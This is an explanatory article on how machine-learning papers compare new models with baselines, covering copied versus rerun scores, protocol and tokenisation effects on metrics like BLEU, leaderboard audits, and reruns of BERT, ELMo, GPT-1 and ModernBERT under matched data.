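# Fair comparison with reproduced baselines when earlier models used different data and preprocessing

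## What a state-of-the-art claim compares

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by hand. The resulting program is called a model. To build one that sorts photographs of skin marks into harmless and suspicious, researchers collect photographs labelled with the right answers, called the training data, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until its answers fit the labels. They use a separate set, the validation data, to choose between versions of the model with different hyperparameters, which are settings such as the model's size, how far each adjustment goes and when to stop training. Trying out many such settings is called tuning. They then use a third set, the test data, to measure how well the finished model does on examples that had no influence on it.

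A benchmark is a public version of this procedure, which lets rival groups compare results. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists its four components: a learning problem, a standard split of a dataset into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image, the metric is accuracy (the share of right answers), and current methods reach about 99.87%. Benchmarks for language models usually fix less, because developers train the models on enormous crawls of the web, and the people who run the test neither know nor control each model's training data.

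Authors who propose a new model compare its score in a table with those of earlier or simpler models, called baselines. If nobody has reported a better score on that test under the same conditions, they call the result the state of the art. These conditions, called the protocol, are the data split, the metric, the evaluation settings, the filtering (rules that remove examples, such as dropping short records) and the preprocessing (changes to the remaining examples, such as resizing images).

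### What goes into a score

On a test set of $n$ examples, a score is an average. Write $x_i$ for an example, $y_i$ for its right answer and $f(x_i)$ for the answer of the model $f$. With a penalty $\ell$ of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the error rate is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

and accuracy is one minus that. Researchers want to know the error the model would make on new examples from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the conditions under which the average is a fair estimate of it: the test examples must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. The first condition means, among other things, that nobody may train the model on the test examples. Apart from that, researchers may have built $f$ by any method and from any other data, and the conditions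 can still hold. So an impeccable test set supports the conclusion that one finished model makes fewer errors than another, and leaves open what made the difference.

Much goes into $f$ besides the idea in a paper's title, most plainly the data. jmtomczak's blog post *Are we all lost in leaderboards, SOTAs in conference papers, and all?* trained the same simple classifier on three different samples of points from four labelled clusters. One sample had 100 points from only two of the clusters, another had 10 points from each cluster, and the third had 100 from each. The two models trained on all four clusters scored above 90% and within one percentage point of each other, although one had ten times as much data. The model trained on two clusters scored more than 40 percentage points lower. A reader who saw only the scores would think somebody had found a much better method, but all three models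 used the same one.

Small details of training also change scores. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 survey papers on machine-learning evaluation, describes training tricks that in 2018 raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, by four percentage points on the ImageNet benchmark. That put it ahead of newer designs that were supposed to have replaced it. The settings of a metric can also change a score without any change to the model. In machine translation, the BLEU score measures overlap with a reference translation and depends on settings that papers often leave out. According to the review, those settings together change the score by as much as 1.8 points, while 0.14 points separated first and second place on one translation dataset.

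Chance also affects the results. Training involves random choices, and a number called the random seed fixes them, so another seed gives a somewhat different model from the same data and code. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Coakley and Kirkpatrick, 2022) cites an extreme case in which 16 identical training runs ended with accuracies from 8.9% to 99%.

A model's score depends on its method, training data, filtering and preprocessing, tuning, the metric and chance, so a gap between two scores can come from any of them. If two models differ in something besides the new idea, and that difference could explain the gain credited to the idea, it is a confound. A matched comparison removes confounds by holding everything fixed except the claimed novelty.

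### Three questions put to one table

Readers use a results table to answer three questions, usually without separating them: which finished system scores higher on this test, which method is better with equal data and effort, and whether the paper's claimed innovation caused the gain.

An invented case shows how the answers can differ. A group builds a model that recognises birds by their song. The paper is about a new component, the "echo layer", and its table has two rows, an earlier model at 82% and the new one at 88%. The earlier group had 10,000 recordings and tried five hyperparameter settings, while the new group had 50,000 and tried a hundred. The new group also changed the loss function, the formula that measures a model's mistakes during training, and mentions this in an appendix. Suppose that both groups used the same protocol, that chance plays no part, and that somebody now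 runs the missing experiments.

| Model | Training recordings | Settings tried | Echo layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, as published | 10,000 | 5 | no | 82% |
| Earlier model, retrained | 50,000 | 100 | no | 86% |
| New model | 50,000 | 100 | yes | 88% |
| New model without the echo layer | 50,000 | 100 | no | 88% |

The new system beats the published one by 6 points, so it is the better choice for identifying birds. The new method accounts for only 2 of those points, because the other 4 came from data and tuning that help the earlier model just as much. The echo layer contributes nothing, and the 2 points come from the loss function described in the appendix. If the retrained earlier model had reached 89%, the new method would have been worse than the earlier one, but the new system would still have beaten the published one.

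A comparison on equal data also needs to state how much data each method received. If each method had been given 10,000 recordings and five settings, the new method might have scored 80% and lost, since some methods do better than others only when they have many examples. A matched comparison therefore shows which method is better only at the data size tested.

Each claim needs different evidence. To rank finished systems, a group has to evaluate both under the same protocol, however they were trained. To rank methods, it has to train both on the same data and search equally hard for good hyperparameters for each. To credit the echo layer, it has to train the new model with and without that layer and change nothing else, which researchers call an ablation. Some benchmarks include such distinctions in their rules. MLPerf Training measures how fast computer systems can train a model to a target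 quality, and MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* page describes two divisions. Entrants in the Closed division must use the same model and optimizer as the reference version, so that differences in time reflect hardware and software. Entrants in the Open division may use any approach that reaches the target.

Liao and colleagues recount a real case much like the birdsong one. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for learning by trial and reward that succeeded an older one, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). PPO's code also contained several refinements, such as better starting weights and rescaled rewards. TRPO with the refinements beats PPO without them. PPO wins when both algorithms have them or neither does, so it was the better method as well as the better system, but most of its advantage came from the refinements.

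In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 technical reports on openly released language models and counted 73 claims that some part of the architecture or training was new. For 19 of these claims, the report included an ablation that compared the model with and without the part at equal size, data and amount of training text. Another 20 rested on a comparison that also changed other things, and 34 had no comparison. Language models read the reports and coded the claims, and no human has yet checked the coding. Even if several claims were misjudged either way, controlled tests would still be a clear minority.

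An untested claim may be true, but the results of testing such changes give reason to withhold credit. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, compared 19 modified versions of a language model with the unmodified one. All 20 models had about 1.2 billion parameters and were trained on the same text, in the same order and with the same settings. Their computation per step agreed to within 0.13%. Across three runs with different seeds, the unmodified model's average score on twelve tests had a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. Six modifications beat it by more than twice that. After a correction for multiple testing, only two remained, with gains of 0.9 and 0.7 points, and one of those two failed to train at 3 billion parameters with each of three seeds.

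This is strong evidence about causes, but Zhao and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each modification, so one that needs different settings could not reach its best performance. Giving every model the same recipe and giving every model the same amount of tuning are both fair comparisons, but a modification can fail in the first and succeed in the second.

### Internal and external validity

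The comparison is made on a single test, and whether a win there means anything elsewhere is a separate question. Liao and colleagues define terms for discussing it. A learning problem is a dataset plus a metric, such as ImageNet scored by accuracy. A task is the broader thing people care about, such as classifying images. A benchmark is a learning problem that researchers treat as a sign of progress on a task.

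Internal validity concerns conclusions within one learning problem. It suffers when the baseline is weak, when the test set contains errors, or when researchers choose models on the same test set so often that the models fit its quirks. External validity concerns whether those conclusions carry over to other learning problems and to the task. In the review's clearest example, models that looked for a collapsed lung in X-ray images had partly learned to detect the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Performance fell by over 20% on clinically relevant groups of images once researchers removed the images with drains. Even in a perfectly matched comparison, one such model might beat another only because it detects drains better.

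The two failures are independent, and fixing one does little to fix the other. Researchers usually answer doubts about external validity by testing on more datasets (more than 65% of the 103 papers that Liao and colleagues sampled used three or fewer datasets). But if the baseline gets too little data or tuning on each dataset, adding more datasets doesn't make the comparison fair.

Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*, similarly distinguishes benchmark progress (a better number under a fixed protocol), method progress (a better technique under stated conditions) and problem progress (a better solution to the real problem). Progress of one kind doesn't guarantee progress of the next. For example, researchers often create test images for low-light enhancement by darkening normal photographs, but the darkened files retain information that a camera in the dark would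 never have captured.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recounts that the ranking of image classifiers on ImageNet held up on many other datasets, including one that researchers built to be as unlike ImageNet as possible and on which they trained every architecture from scratch. The accuracies did not carry over, even between similar datasets. A ranking from a matched comparison therefore has a fair chance of holding on other data, but a score copied from an earlier paper applies only to the conditions that produced it.

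### Four ways to get a baseline number

The most laborious way to obtain a baseline is reimplementation, or writing new code for the earlier model from the description in its paper. The new authors then control the data, the tuning and the evaluation, but they cannot be sure they have built the right model, because papers leave out details. The researcher Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers without looking at the original code and succeeded for 63.5% of them (cited in Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026, *Position*).

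Retraining with the original authors' released code removes much of that doubt. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of 22 highly cited papers. They succeeded, at least in part, with 86% of the papers that came with code and data and 33% of those that came with data alone. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) gives the counts as 6 of 7 and 5 of 15, so the samples are small and the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. The baseline may still need tuning, because the settings in the released code suited the original data and may work badly on the new data. The code may also lack a step that contributed to the published score, such as ensembling (combining several models' answers), which Hicsonmez and colleagues say authors sometimes use and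 barely report.

Downloading an earlier model's finished weights and running them on the new test takes less work than retraining the model. If done carefully, this matches the test examples, the metric and the evaluation settings. The training data, filtering and tuning remain whatever the earlier group chose, and Hicsonmez and colleagues note that those choices can hardly ever be determined from the weights alone. The earlier model may have been trained on more data than the new one, or even on some of the test examples. The inputs also need the original preprocessing, and a small departure from it can lower the score for reasons unrelated to the model. A careful run of released weights is therefore enough to rank finished systems, but not the methods used to build them.

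Copying a score from an earlier paper requires no new experiments, but it doesn't control for differences in setup. Researchers who copy a score know the split, the filters and the version of the metric only as far as the earlier paper describes them. Of the 40 reports in Türkoğlu's sample, 22 took at least some comparison scores from other reports, and 8 reran the competing models under one setup.

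A baseline also has no single agreed score to copy. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, collected results from 885 papers on learning from networks of linked items. In 67.1% of them, at least one method had a score significantly below one that another paper had already published for it. Ritzert acknowledges that the collection may mix some results from different protocols, which would inflate that share. Anyone who copies a score must also judge whether two published numbers came from the same test.

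## Copying scores from earlier papers

An author who copies a baseline score takes it from an earlier paper that used the same dataset and a metric of the same name, then puts it in a table beside a score from a new experiment. Two groups can use the same dataset and metric names and still test on different examples, accept different right answers or penalise mistakes differently. The gap between their scores then includes the effect of those differences, and a reader of the table can't separate it from the effect of the model.

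### One name for several tests

Sometimes the test examples differ. Post (2018) points out in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* that the 2014 contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has two English–German test sets with the same name. The organisers found problems in about 10% of the sentences and scored the entrants on the remaining 2,737. They later corrected the faulty sentences and released a full set of 3,004. Many researchers don't know that there are two sets, so they don't say which one they used.

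Scores also depend on the set of classes. Suppose a model labels 1,000 satellite images by land use and makes 150 mistakes, 60 of which confuse pasture with cropland. Its accuracy is 85%. If a group merges pasture and cropland into one class, those 60 mistakes no longer count, and the same predictions have an accuracy of 91%.

A copied score can mislead even a group that carefully follows the test described in the earlier paper. The LeWorldModel paper reports that its model, which finds its way to goals in simulated environments, succeeded 87% of the time in an environment called TwoRoom. In the test it describes, the goal lies 100 time steps ahead and the model has 150 steps to reach it. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent study, ran the released weights under those settings and found a success rate of 14.0%. With the settings in the released code, which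 put the goal 25 steps ahead and allow 50 steps, the weights reached 42 of 50 goals (84.0%), and chance could explain the difference from 87%. A group that tested its own model as the paper describes and copied the 87% would therefore be comparing its result with a score from a much easier test.

### How tokenisation moves a BLEU score

Machine translation has the longest record of this problem, because nearly all its researchers use the same metric. BLEU compares a system's output with a human translation, called the reference. Software first splits both texts into tokens, which are roughly words and punctuation marks. For runs of one, two, three and four consecutive tokens, it then computes $p_1$ to $p_4$, the share of the runs in the output that also occur in the reference. With $c$ tokens in the output and $r$ in the reference, the score is

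$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot \min\left(1,\ e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}.$$

The second factor penalises output that is shorter than the reference. Tokenisation determines what counts as a token, so it affects both lengths and all four shares.

*Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) scores one output of seven glosses against a reference of ten, using the same software with two settings. Glosses are written labels for signs, and some end in an asterisk, such as HAMBURG1*.

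| | Split at spaces only | Default tokeniser |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in output and reference | 7 and 10 | 11 and 16 |
| Single tokens that match | 57.1% | 63.6% |
| Runs of two that match | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| Runs of three that match | 10.0% | 33.3% |
| Runs of four that match | 6.2% | 25.0% |
| BLEU | 10.18 | 25.61 |

When the text is split at spaces, four of the seven glosses match, but no run of three or four glosses does. The software replaces these zero counts with small values, because a single zero would make the whole score zero. The default tokeniser turns each asterisk into a separate token, so the three asterisks in the output match asterisks in the reference, as do several longer runs that contain them. The score more than doubles, although the output is the same.

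Such accidents matter less over a whole test set, but the remaining differences are often larger than the gains claimed for new methods. Post took the output of one system from the 2017 contest in twelve translation directions and processed output and reference in three common ways. The scores differed by about 1 point on average, and most for German to English. Ignoring upper and lower case made the differences larger. For English to Finnish, a second reference translation raised the score from 22.04 to 25.25. Researchers can also mistakenly replace rare words with an "unknown" mark in the reference as well as in the output. The marks then match one another, which alone raised the English–Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4. Post's own early code accidentally altered the reference and shifted scores by half a point.

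Readers could correct for these differences if authors described their settings. Post tried to determine the settings used in seven well-cited papers but could not do so with certainty for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) annotated 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 to measure how common copying had become. Few papers copied scores before 2015, but nearly 40% of those from 2019 and 2020 compared new results with copied ones. In the same two years, 38.5% of papers claimed a better method although the systems they compared had used different data. To test how much processing affects scores, Marie and colleagues took a leading Japanese–English system from the 2020 contest and applied common processing steps to its output and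 the reference. Its BLEU score ranged from 25.5 to 27.8. The system that ranked first by BLEU had 26.6, so a copied score with different processing could have reversed the order of the two systems.

Even with better documentation, copying scores also prevents researchers from testing whether a difference between two translation systems exceeds chance. The test requires the output of both systems, and a copied score comes without that output.

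### The same model with two scores

These results are old and cover only one metric. The best source on current practice across many tests is *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 152 papers from 2019 to 2025. Developers train these models on large collections of satellite images, and users adapt them to tasks such as mapping crops or floods. For the audit, language models extracted the results and the conditions behind them, a second pass flagged disagreements, and one of the researchers checked those disagreements against the papers.

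After corrections, Corley and colleagues had 11,488 results. They grouped those that agreed on the model, benchmark, metric, share of training data and method of adaptation. Such methods include fine-tuning, which continues to train the whole model, and linear probing, which trains only a simple final layer. They removed generic baselines, such as randomly initialised networks. They also removed object detection benchmarks, because researchers in that area use one metric name for several different measures. This left 252 groups with results from two or more papers. For each group they computed the spread, the highest reported score minus the lowest.

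The median spread was 0.1 points, so most published numbers agree. But 47 groups (18.7%) had a spread of at least 5 points, 18 had at least 10, and 6 had more than 20. Differences between random seeds under a fixed protocol are typically around 1 point.

| Model | Benchmark | Lowest score | Highest score | What the papers leave unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | UCMerced | 43.5 | 88.8 | prompts, model version, scoring, test images |
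| CROMA | m-Cashew-Plantation | 30.1 | 62.2 | the decoder |
| DOFA | m-Cashew-Plantation | 27.7 | 53.9 | the decoder |
| Satlas | m-Cashew-Plantation | 25.1 | 49.1 | the decoder |
| Scale-MAE | NWPU-RESISC45 | 78.0 | 95.7 | whether the model stayed frozen |

Two papers report very different scores for CROMA on the task of outlining cashew plantations. One gives a mean intersection over union of 30.1, and the other gives 62.2. This metric is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the area that either of them covers, averaged over the classes. Researchers whose new model scores 50 could copy the first number and claim a gain of 20 points, or copy the second and report a loss of 12.

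The most likely explanation is the decoder, the part that turns a model's internal features into a map. The group that reported 62.2 used a decoder called UPerNet, but it is unclear from the papers whether the others did. That group also reported the highest scores for DOFA and Satlas on this benchmark, which suggests a different recipe rather than a mistake with one model. The three models rank in the same order by their lowest scores as by their highest, so a ranking within one recipe may be sound even when its scores can't be compared with scores from other recipes.

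Corley and colleagues don't call these gaps failed replications, because nobody can establish that without first matching the evaluation recipes. Some of the 47 gaps may also come from grouping results that don't belong together. Five annotators checked the extracted data for 37 of the papers and agreed with 89.3% of it. Their disagreements about results mostly concerned the labels for protocol and training share, which the grouping depends on, and seldom the scores.

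Some of the small spreads behind the low median may reflect copying instead of replication, since copied scores match exactly. Seven papers gave a score for Scale-MAE in the group shown above, but as Corley and colleagues note, finding the same score in several papers doesn't show that each group ran the experiment. A copied score can even belong to another model. One paper's scores for ResNet-50 match those from an earlier experiment with the smaller ResNet-18.

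Authors often have little choice but to copy. Of the 152 papers, 59 (39%) come without released weights, and 29 of those offer code only, so anyone who wants to rerun the model has to train it again. The papers also spread their tests over 401 benchmarks, and 35% of those that Corley and colleagues could check used none of the ten most common. A group with a new model will often find that its competitors' weights are missing, that their scores are on other tests, or both. (Most of the models also learned from a mixture of data that no other paper used, which is a separate obstacle to comparison.)

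### Better scores already in print

The audit counted disagreements in either direction. For graph learning, Ritzert counted only those that favor a new model, where authors reported a lower score for a baseline than others had already published. By October 2026 the leaderboard held 27,723 results on 111 datasets.

Outdated scores make up 16.8% of individual results, but 67.1% of papers contain at least one. These rates are compatible because a paper can report several results, any of which could be outdated. If outdated scores occurred at random, a paper with six comparable results would contain at least one with probability $1 - 0.832^6$, or about 67%.

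The size of the shortfall matters more. Ritzert measures how far the score listed in a paper falls below the best published score for the same method, as a fraction of its distance from the state of the art. If a paper lists a baseline at 70, the best published score for that baseline is 76 and the state of the art is 80, the result is 6/10. In 38.5% of the cases, using the best published score would have closed at least half of the gap to the state of the art.

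The most serious limit is still that the analysis may mix protocols. Ritzert uses rules to catch such cases but notes that even people find compatibility hard to judge. The software also matches methods by name, so a plain network and a version with extra components count as one if they share a name. When neither paper reports a standard deviation, any difference counts as significant, and Ritzert doesn't correct for the number of comparisons. Picking the best of all earlier values also favours lucky runs and easier protocols. In ten papers that Ritzert checked by hand, the software had captured only 63.9% of the results, so it must also overlook some better scores, an error in the opposite direction.

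The 67.1% is therefore best read as the share of papers that report a lower score for some baseline than a reader could find elsewhere. Possible reasons include weak tuning in a rerun and an old score copied from an earlier paper. The rate was lower for the OGB datasets, whose maintainers keep a public leaderboard by hand, as one would expect if some authors didn't know about the better score.

### When the test changes after the score

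A copied score can be correct when first published but wrong later. The clearest examples come from relational learning, which makes predictions from databases with several linked tables, such as customers, orders and products. Hayler, Flöge and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning*, say that copying self-reported scores is common in the field and admit doing it themselves. Most of these scores come from the RelBench benchmark.

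In early 2026 the maintainers of RelBench fixed an error in one task that had leaked future information into the data. When Hayler and colleagues reran the affected methods on the corrected task, the scores were two to six points lower than the published ones. The metric was ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 50% is guessing. A new method tested on the corrected task would look several points worse than an equally good one whose scores were published before the fix.

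Two groups can also use the same version of the data but let their models see different parts of it. RelBench freezes the database at a fixed date, and models predict everything after that date from what came before. Some groups' own data-loading code also gives the model whatever entered the database up to the moment of each prediction. For six of the seven databases the two rules are equivalent, because every prediction falls on the cut-off date. In the seventh, on Formula 1 racing, the predictions span three to six years, and the same model scores over ten points lower on the two classification tasks under RelBench's rule. Hayler and colleagues consider both rules valid, but scores obtained under different rules are not comparable.

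Copying a score also copies the effect of any bug behind it. In the second version of RelBench, the published scores for LightGBM, a standard method for single tables, were 50% on some tasks. Hayler and colleagues found that the code had given the model only missing values at test time, so any paper that copied those scores would have compared its model with an unfairly weak baseline.

The RelArena framework replaces copied scores by running all methods on the same data with the same tuning procedure. It rates methods by Elo, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of head-to-head comparisons. Based on the scores their authors reported, RelGNN was rated 1949 and the older GraphSAGE 1691. After the rerun, RelGNN fell to 1503 and GraphSAGE rose to 1714, putting GraphSAGE ahead.

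The lower score in the rerun doesn't prove that the published score is wrong. RelGNN's training code was never released, so Hayler and colleagues had to write their own, and they tried ten configurations, while the released models imply a grid of over 25,000. They attribute most of the drop to tuning. They also disclose a conflict of interest, since they work at or with Prior Labs, whose own model ranks first among the methods that use RelArena's standard tuning. They published all the code so others can check their work, but reruns by a competitor need as much scrutiny as copied scores.

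Vysyaraju, Duvvuri and colleagues (2026), in *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks*, measured how far copied scores can mislead. They had a language model propose changes to the training recipes of 25 image classifiers, and compared the results with accuracies stored in a public collection of models. Then they retrained the original versions of 19 of the classifiers as controls. For the four that the search had picked out as successes, the stored accuracies were 12.8 points lower than the controls', so an apparent gain of 9.0 points became a loss of 3.9.

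For the 13 classifiers that the search had not selected, stored and fresh accuracies differed by only 1.4 points on average, so the selection caused the problem. An apparent gain is the true gain plus the amount by which the stored score is too low. A search for the largest apparent gains will therefore favour models whose stored scores are too low, even if most stored scores are accurate. The same bias can arise without an automated search, when researchers try their method on several benchmarks and focus the paper on those where it beats the copied scores by the most.

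Across the 19 classifiers, Vysyaraju and colleagues fitted a line that relates the two kinds of gain, in percentage points:

$$\text{gain over fresh control} = 0.214 \times \text{gain over stored score} - 1.9.$$

The fitted line predicts that each additional point of apparent gain adds about a fifth of a point after retraining, and it predicts no real gain until the apparent gain reaches almost 9 points. The correlation is modest (0.43) and all the data come from one training protocol, so these numbers are not suitable for correcting other results. They do show that the error from copying scores can be larger than the effect being measured.

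### Labels and shared tools

The easiest remedy is to label each number. Corley and colleagues ask authors to mark every baseline in a table as copied, with the source paper and its protocol, or as rerun, with the configuration. If a rerun differs greatly from the published score, the authors should point that out instead of quietly replacing the old number. Corley and colleagues consider a table unfair if its authors ran only their own method and copied all the baselines without notes on the protocol. Reruns are still rare in reports on language models. Türkoğlu found that 8 of 40 reran the competing models under one setup.

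Readers can use a label to see which scores to doubt, but it doesn't make two scores comparable. For a stronger guarantee, researchers need to compute their scores with the same software. Post wrote a program called SacreBLEU for this purpose. It downloads the test set itself, so users don't handle the reference, and prints a line that records the test set, the number of references, the tokeniser and its own version. Post modelled it on practice in parsing, the analysis of sentence structure, where researchers had used one scoring program with one settings file for decades and could compare their scores across papers.

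SacreBLEU helped less than it could have because, as Marie and colleagues found, some papers compared its scores with scores from other programs or left out the line that records the settings. They advise against comparing copied scores, and where it is unavoidable they would allow it only between scores computed with the same tool in exactly the same way. Using the same scoring program also doesn't remove differences in training data.

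The widely used package lm-evaluation-harness gives each test for language models a version number and fixes the whole evaluation, so that anyone can reproduce a score from the names of the model and the test. In geospatial research, by contrast, the shared resources are mostly collections of datasets with fixed splits, according to Corley and colleagues, and each group still writes its own training code. Groups then choose different learning rates, image crops and ways of averaging over classes, and the gaps in the audit appear even on shared data. Corley and colleagues propose one tool that a third party maintains and every developer runs.

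Critics of a fixed set of tests worry that researchers will tune their models to it and neglect everything else. Corley and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen and suggest giving the tests version numbers, adding held-out regions and time periods, and letting researchers propose new tasks. Experience with ImageNet suggests that the danger is real but limited, since after years of reuse, classifiers were less accurate on other datasets but kept their ranking.

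The objection applies to a test that never changes. A shared tool makes tests easier to change because its maintainers can replace the data for everyone at once. But each replacement makes the old scores obsolete, as the correction to RelBench did. The maintainers then have to rerun every baseline, which they can do only for models whose weights or training code they can get.

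## Baselines that learned from different training data

Scoring models with the same tool does not remove differences in their training data, which are largest for models built in two stages. During pretraining, a model learns general patterns from a huge collection of text, images or genomes, usually without human labels. Researchers then adapt it to a task with a much smaller labelled dataset, for example by fine-tuning. A benchmark normally fixes the labelled dataset but not the pretraining data, which each developer chooses. Corley and colleagues report that 94 of 126 geospatial papers used a pretraining mixture that no other paper used, so most comparisons in that field compare data as well as methods.

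### Two methods on two datasets

In a hypothetical case, a group reports that its new method scores 79 and the old one 70, but the new model also learned from a newer and larger dataset. Some of the 9-point gain may therefore come from the data.

| | Old data | New data | Gain from the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 70 | 76 | 6 |
| New method | 72 | 79 | 7 |
| Gain from the new method | 2 | 3 | |

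The group's paper would contain only the 70 and the 79. Somebody who also had the other two scores could split the gain of 9 in two ways. Changing the data first and then the method gives

$$79 - 70 = (76 - 70) + (79 - 76) = 6 + 3,$$

so the method accounts for 3 points. Changing the method first gives

$$79 - 70 = (72 - 70) + (79 - 72) = 2 + 7,$$

so the method accounts for 2. The two answers differ because the new method gets more out of the new data than the old method does. Statisticians call this an interaction, and its size here is

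$$79 - 76 - 72 + 70 = 1.$$

Both splits are correct. A group that already has the new data and is considering switching methods can expect to gain 3 points, while a group that has only the old data can expect 2. The average, 2.5, does not correspond to any experiment that either group could run. The choice of split hardly matters in this example because the data accounts for most of the gain either way. It would matter a lot if the old method had scored 80 on the new data, because the new method would then be better on the old data but worse on the new, and no single number could describe its effect.

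### BERT and the models it replaced

The best-known test of this kind compares three language models from 2018. OpenAI's GPT-1 learned to predict each word from the words to its left. ELMo combined two separate models, one reading left to right and the other right to left. BERT hid about 15% of the words in a text and learned to fill them in from the words on both sides, and it scored far higher than the other two.

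*On the Comparability of Pre-trained Language Models* (Aßenmacher and Heumann, 2020) lists the training texts of eight language models from 2018 and 2019. Only BERT and its successor ALBERT used the same combination of sources. ELMo's corpus had about 830 million words, roughly a quarter of BERT's. Five of the eight models used a collection of 11,038 books that was no longer available for download by the time of the paper. Aßenmacher and Heumann concluded that nobody could fully separate the contributions of better designs, larger corpora and more computing power, and they didn't try to quantify them.

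In *On "Scientific Debt" in NLP*, Nityasya, Wibowo and colleagues (2023) retrained all three models on BERT's original data of about 3.3 billion words, using BERT's tokeniser and its network of about 110 million weights. The models differed only in their training objective, the way each learns to predict words. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark, using the same grid of 42 runs per task for every model (seven learning rates, two batch sizes and three seeds), and averaged the scores over the eight tasks.

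| Model | As published | Rerun | Rerun with a fifth of the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 | 78.0 | 74.8 |
| ELMo | 70.3 | 76.8 | |
| GPT-1 | 74.4 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| GPT-1 combined with a right-to-left twin | | 76.3 | 75.9 |

BERT's lead over ELMo fell from 8.8 points to 1.2, because ELMo gained 6.5 points and BERT's rerun scored 1.1 points below its published result. BERT's lead over GPT-1 fell from 4.7 points to 2.6. So BERT's objective was better than the others, but it accounted for only a small part of BERT's published advantage over ELMo.

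Nityasya and colleagues credit ELMo's 6.5-point gain in the rerun to the combination of more text, a transformer, and full fine-tuning. The original ELMo used an older kind of network, and its users kept its weights frozen when they adapted it to a task. The rerun also combined the two halves of ELMo in a slightly different way, which added about half a point in early tests. Even if a model with so many changes is no longer ELMo, the changes had nothing to do with BERT's own idea, and GPT-1 had already used both the transformer and full fine-tuning. GPT-1 gained only 1 point in the rerun, which Nityasya and colleagues attribute to the larger and better dataset.

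The last column of the table shows that the methods' relative performance depends on how long they train. After 200,000 training steps instead of a million, BERT led GPT-1 by only half a point, and a simple combination of a left-to-right and a right-to-left model beat BERT by 1.1 points. This is probably because BERT learns only from the words it hides, while a left-to-right model learns from every word. A group with little computing power could reasonably have preferred the older approach, but could not have known this from the published scores.

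These results come from one English benchmark with a single test-set submission per model, though validation scores over three seeds show broadly the same pattern. Nityasya and colleagues think it rather likely that the gaps would change under other settings. The rerun therefore measures BERT's advantage on BERT's data, like the 3 in the invented table, and the advantage on ELMo's smaller corpus remains unknown.

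### Gains that reverse and gains that survive

BERT kept a smaller lead over ELMo, but a more recent comparison reversed the order of ModernBERT and DeBERTaV3. The developers of ModernBERT, a faster successor to BERT, had reported better scores than DeBERTaV3, until then the strongest model of its type, but they didn't disclose their training data. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, 2025) avoided this problem by comparing the models in French, because French versions of DeBERTaV3 and of RoBERTa, an improved BERT, had already been trained on the same public dataset of 275 billion tokens. The researchers trained a French ModernBERT on that dataset too, then fine-tuned all three models on the same tasks.

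DeBERTaV3 came first, ModernBERT second and RoBERTa third on all five tasks. On question answering, they scored 83.0, 81.3 and 80.4. Some gaps are too small to be meaningful. In name recognition, for example, ModernBERT led RoBERTa by 0.04 points, while the standard deviation of RoBERTa's scores across seeds was almost 1. Where the gaps were larger, ModernBERT kept its advantage over RoBERTa after the training data were matched, but its advantage over DeBERTaV3 reversed. The result shows that nobody should have credited the English scores to the models' design, but because the tests were in French, it doesn't show that those scores were wrong.

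ModernBERT and DeBERTaV3 trained on the same dataset, but ModernBERT processed a trillion tokens, going through the data more than three times, while DeBERTaV3 went through it once. ModernBERT still used only 1,300 GPU-hours (hours of running one training processor), against DeBERTaV3's 2,700. A comparison with equal computing time could have ended differently, although Antoun and colleagues note that much of ModernBERT's speed comes from engineering that DeBERTaV3's code lacked at the time.

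They also trained ModernBERT on a second, carefully filtered dataset with over three times as many distinct tokens, and no score changed by more than 0.6 points. New data can evidently matter less than a new method, so a difference in training data is a reason to check a gain but doesn't by itself show that the gain is false.

The Canon layer, a small addition to the transformer, gives the clearest gain that survives such a check. A transformer moves information between tokens only through attention, which can reach any earlier token but is inefficient when the model needs only the last few. A Canon layer adds to each token's internal representation a weighted sum of its own values and those of the three tokens before it. Using four Canon layers in each block increases the model's number of weights by less than 0.2%.

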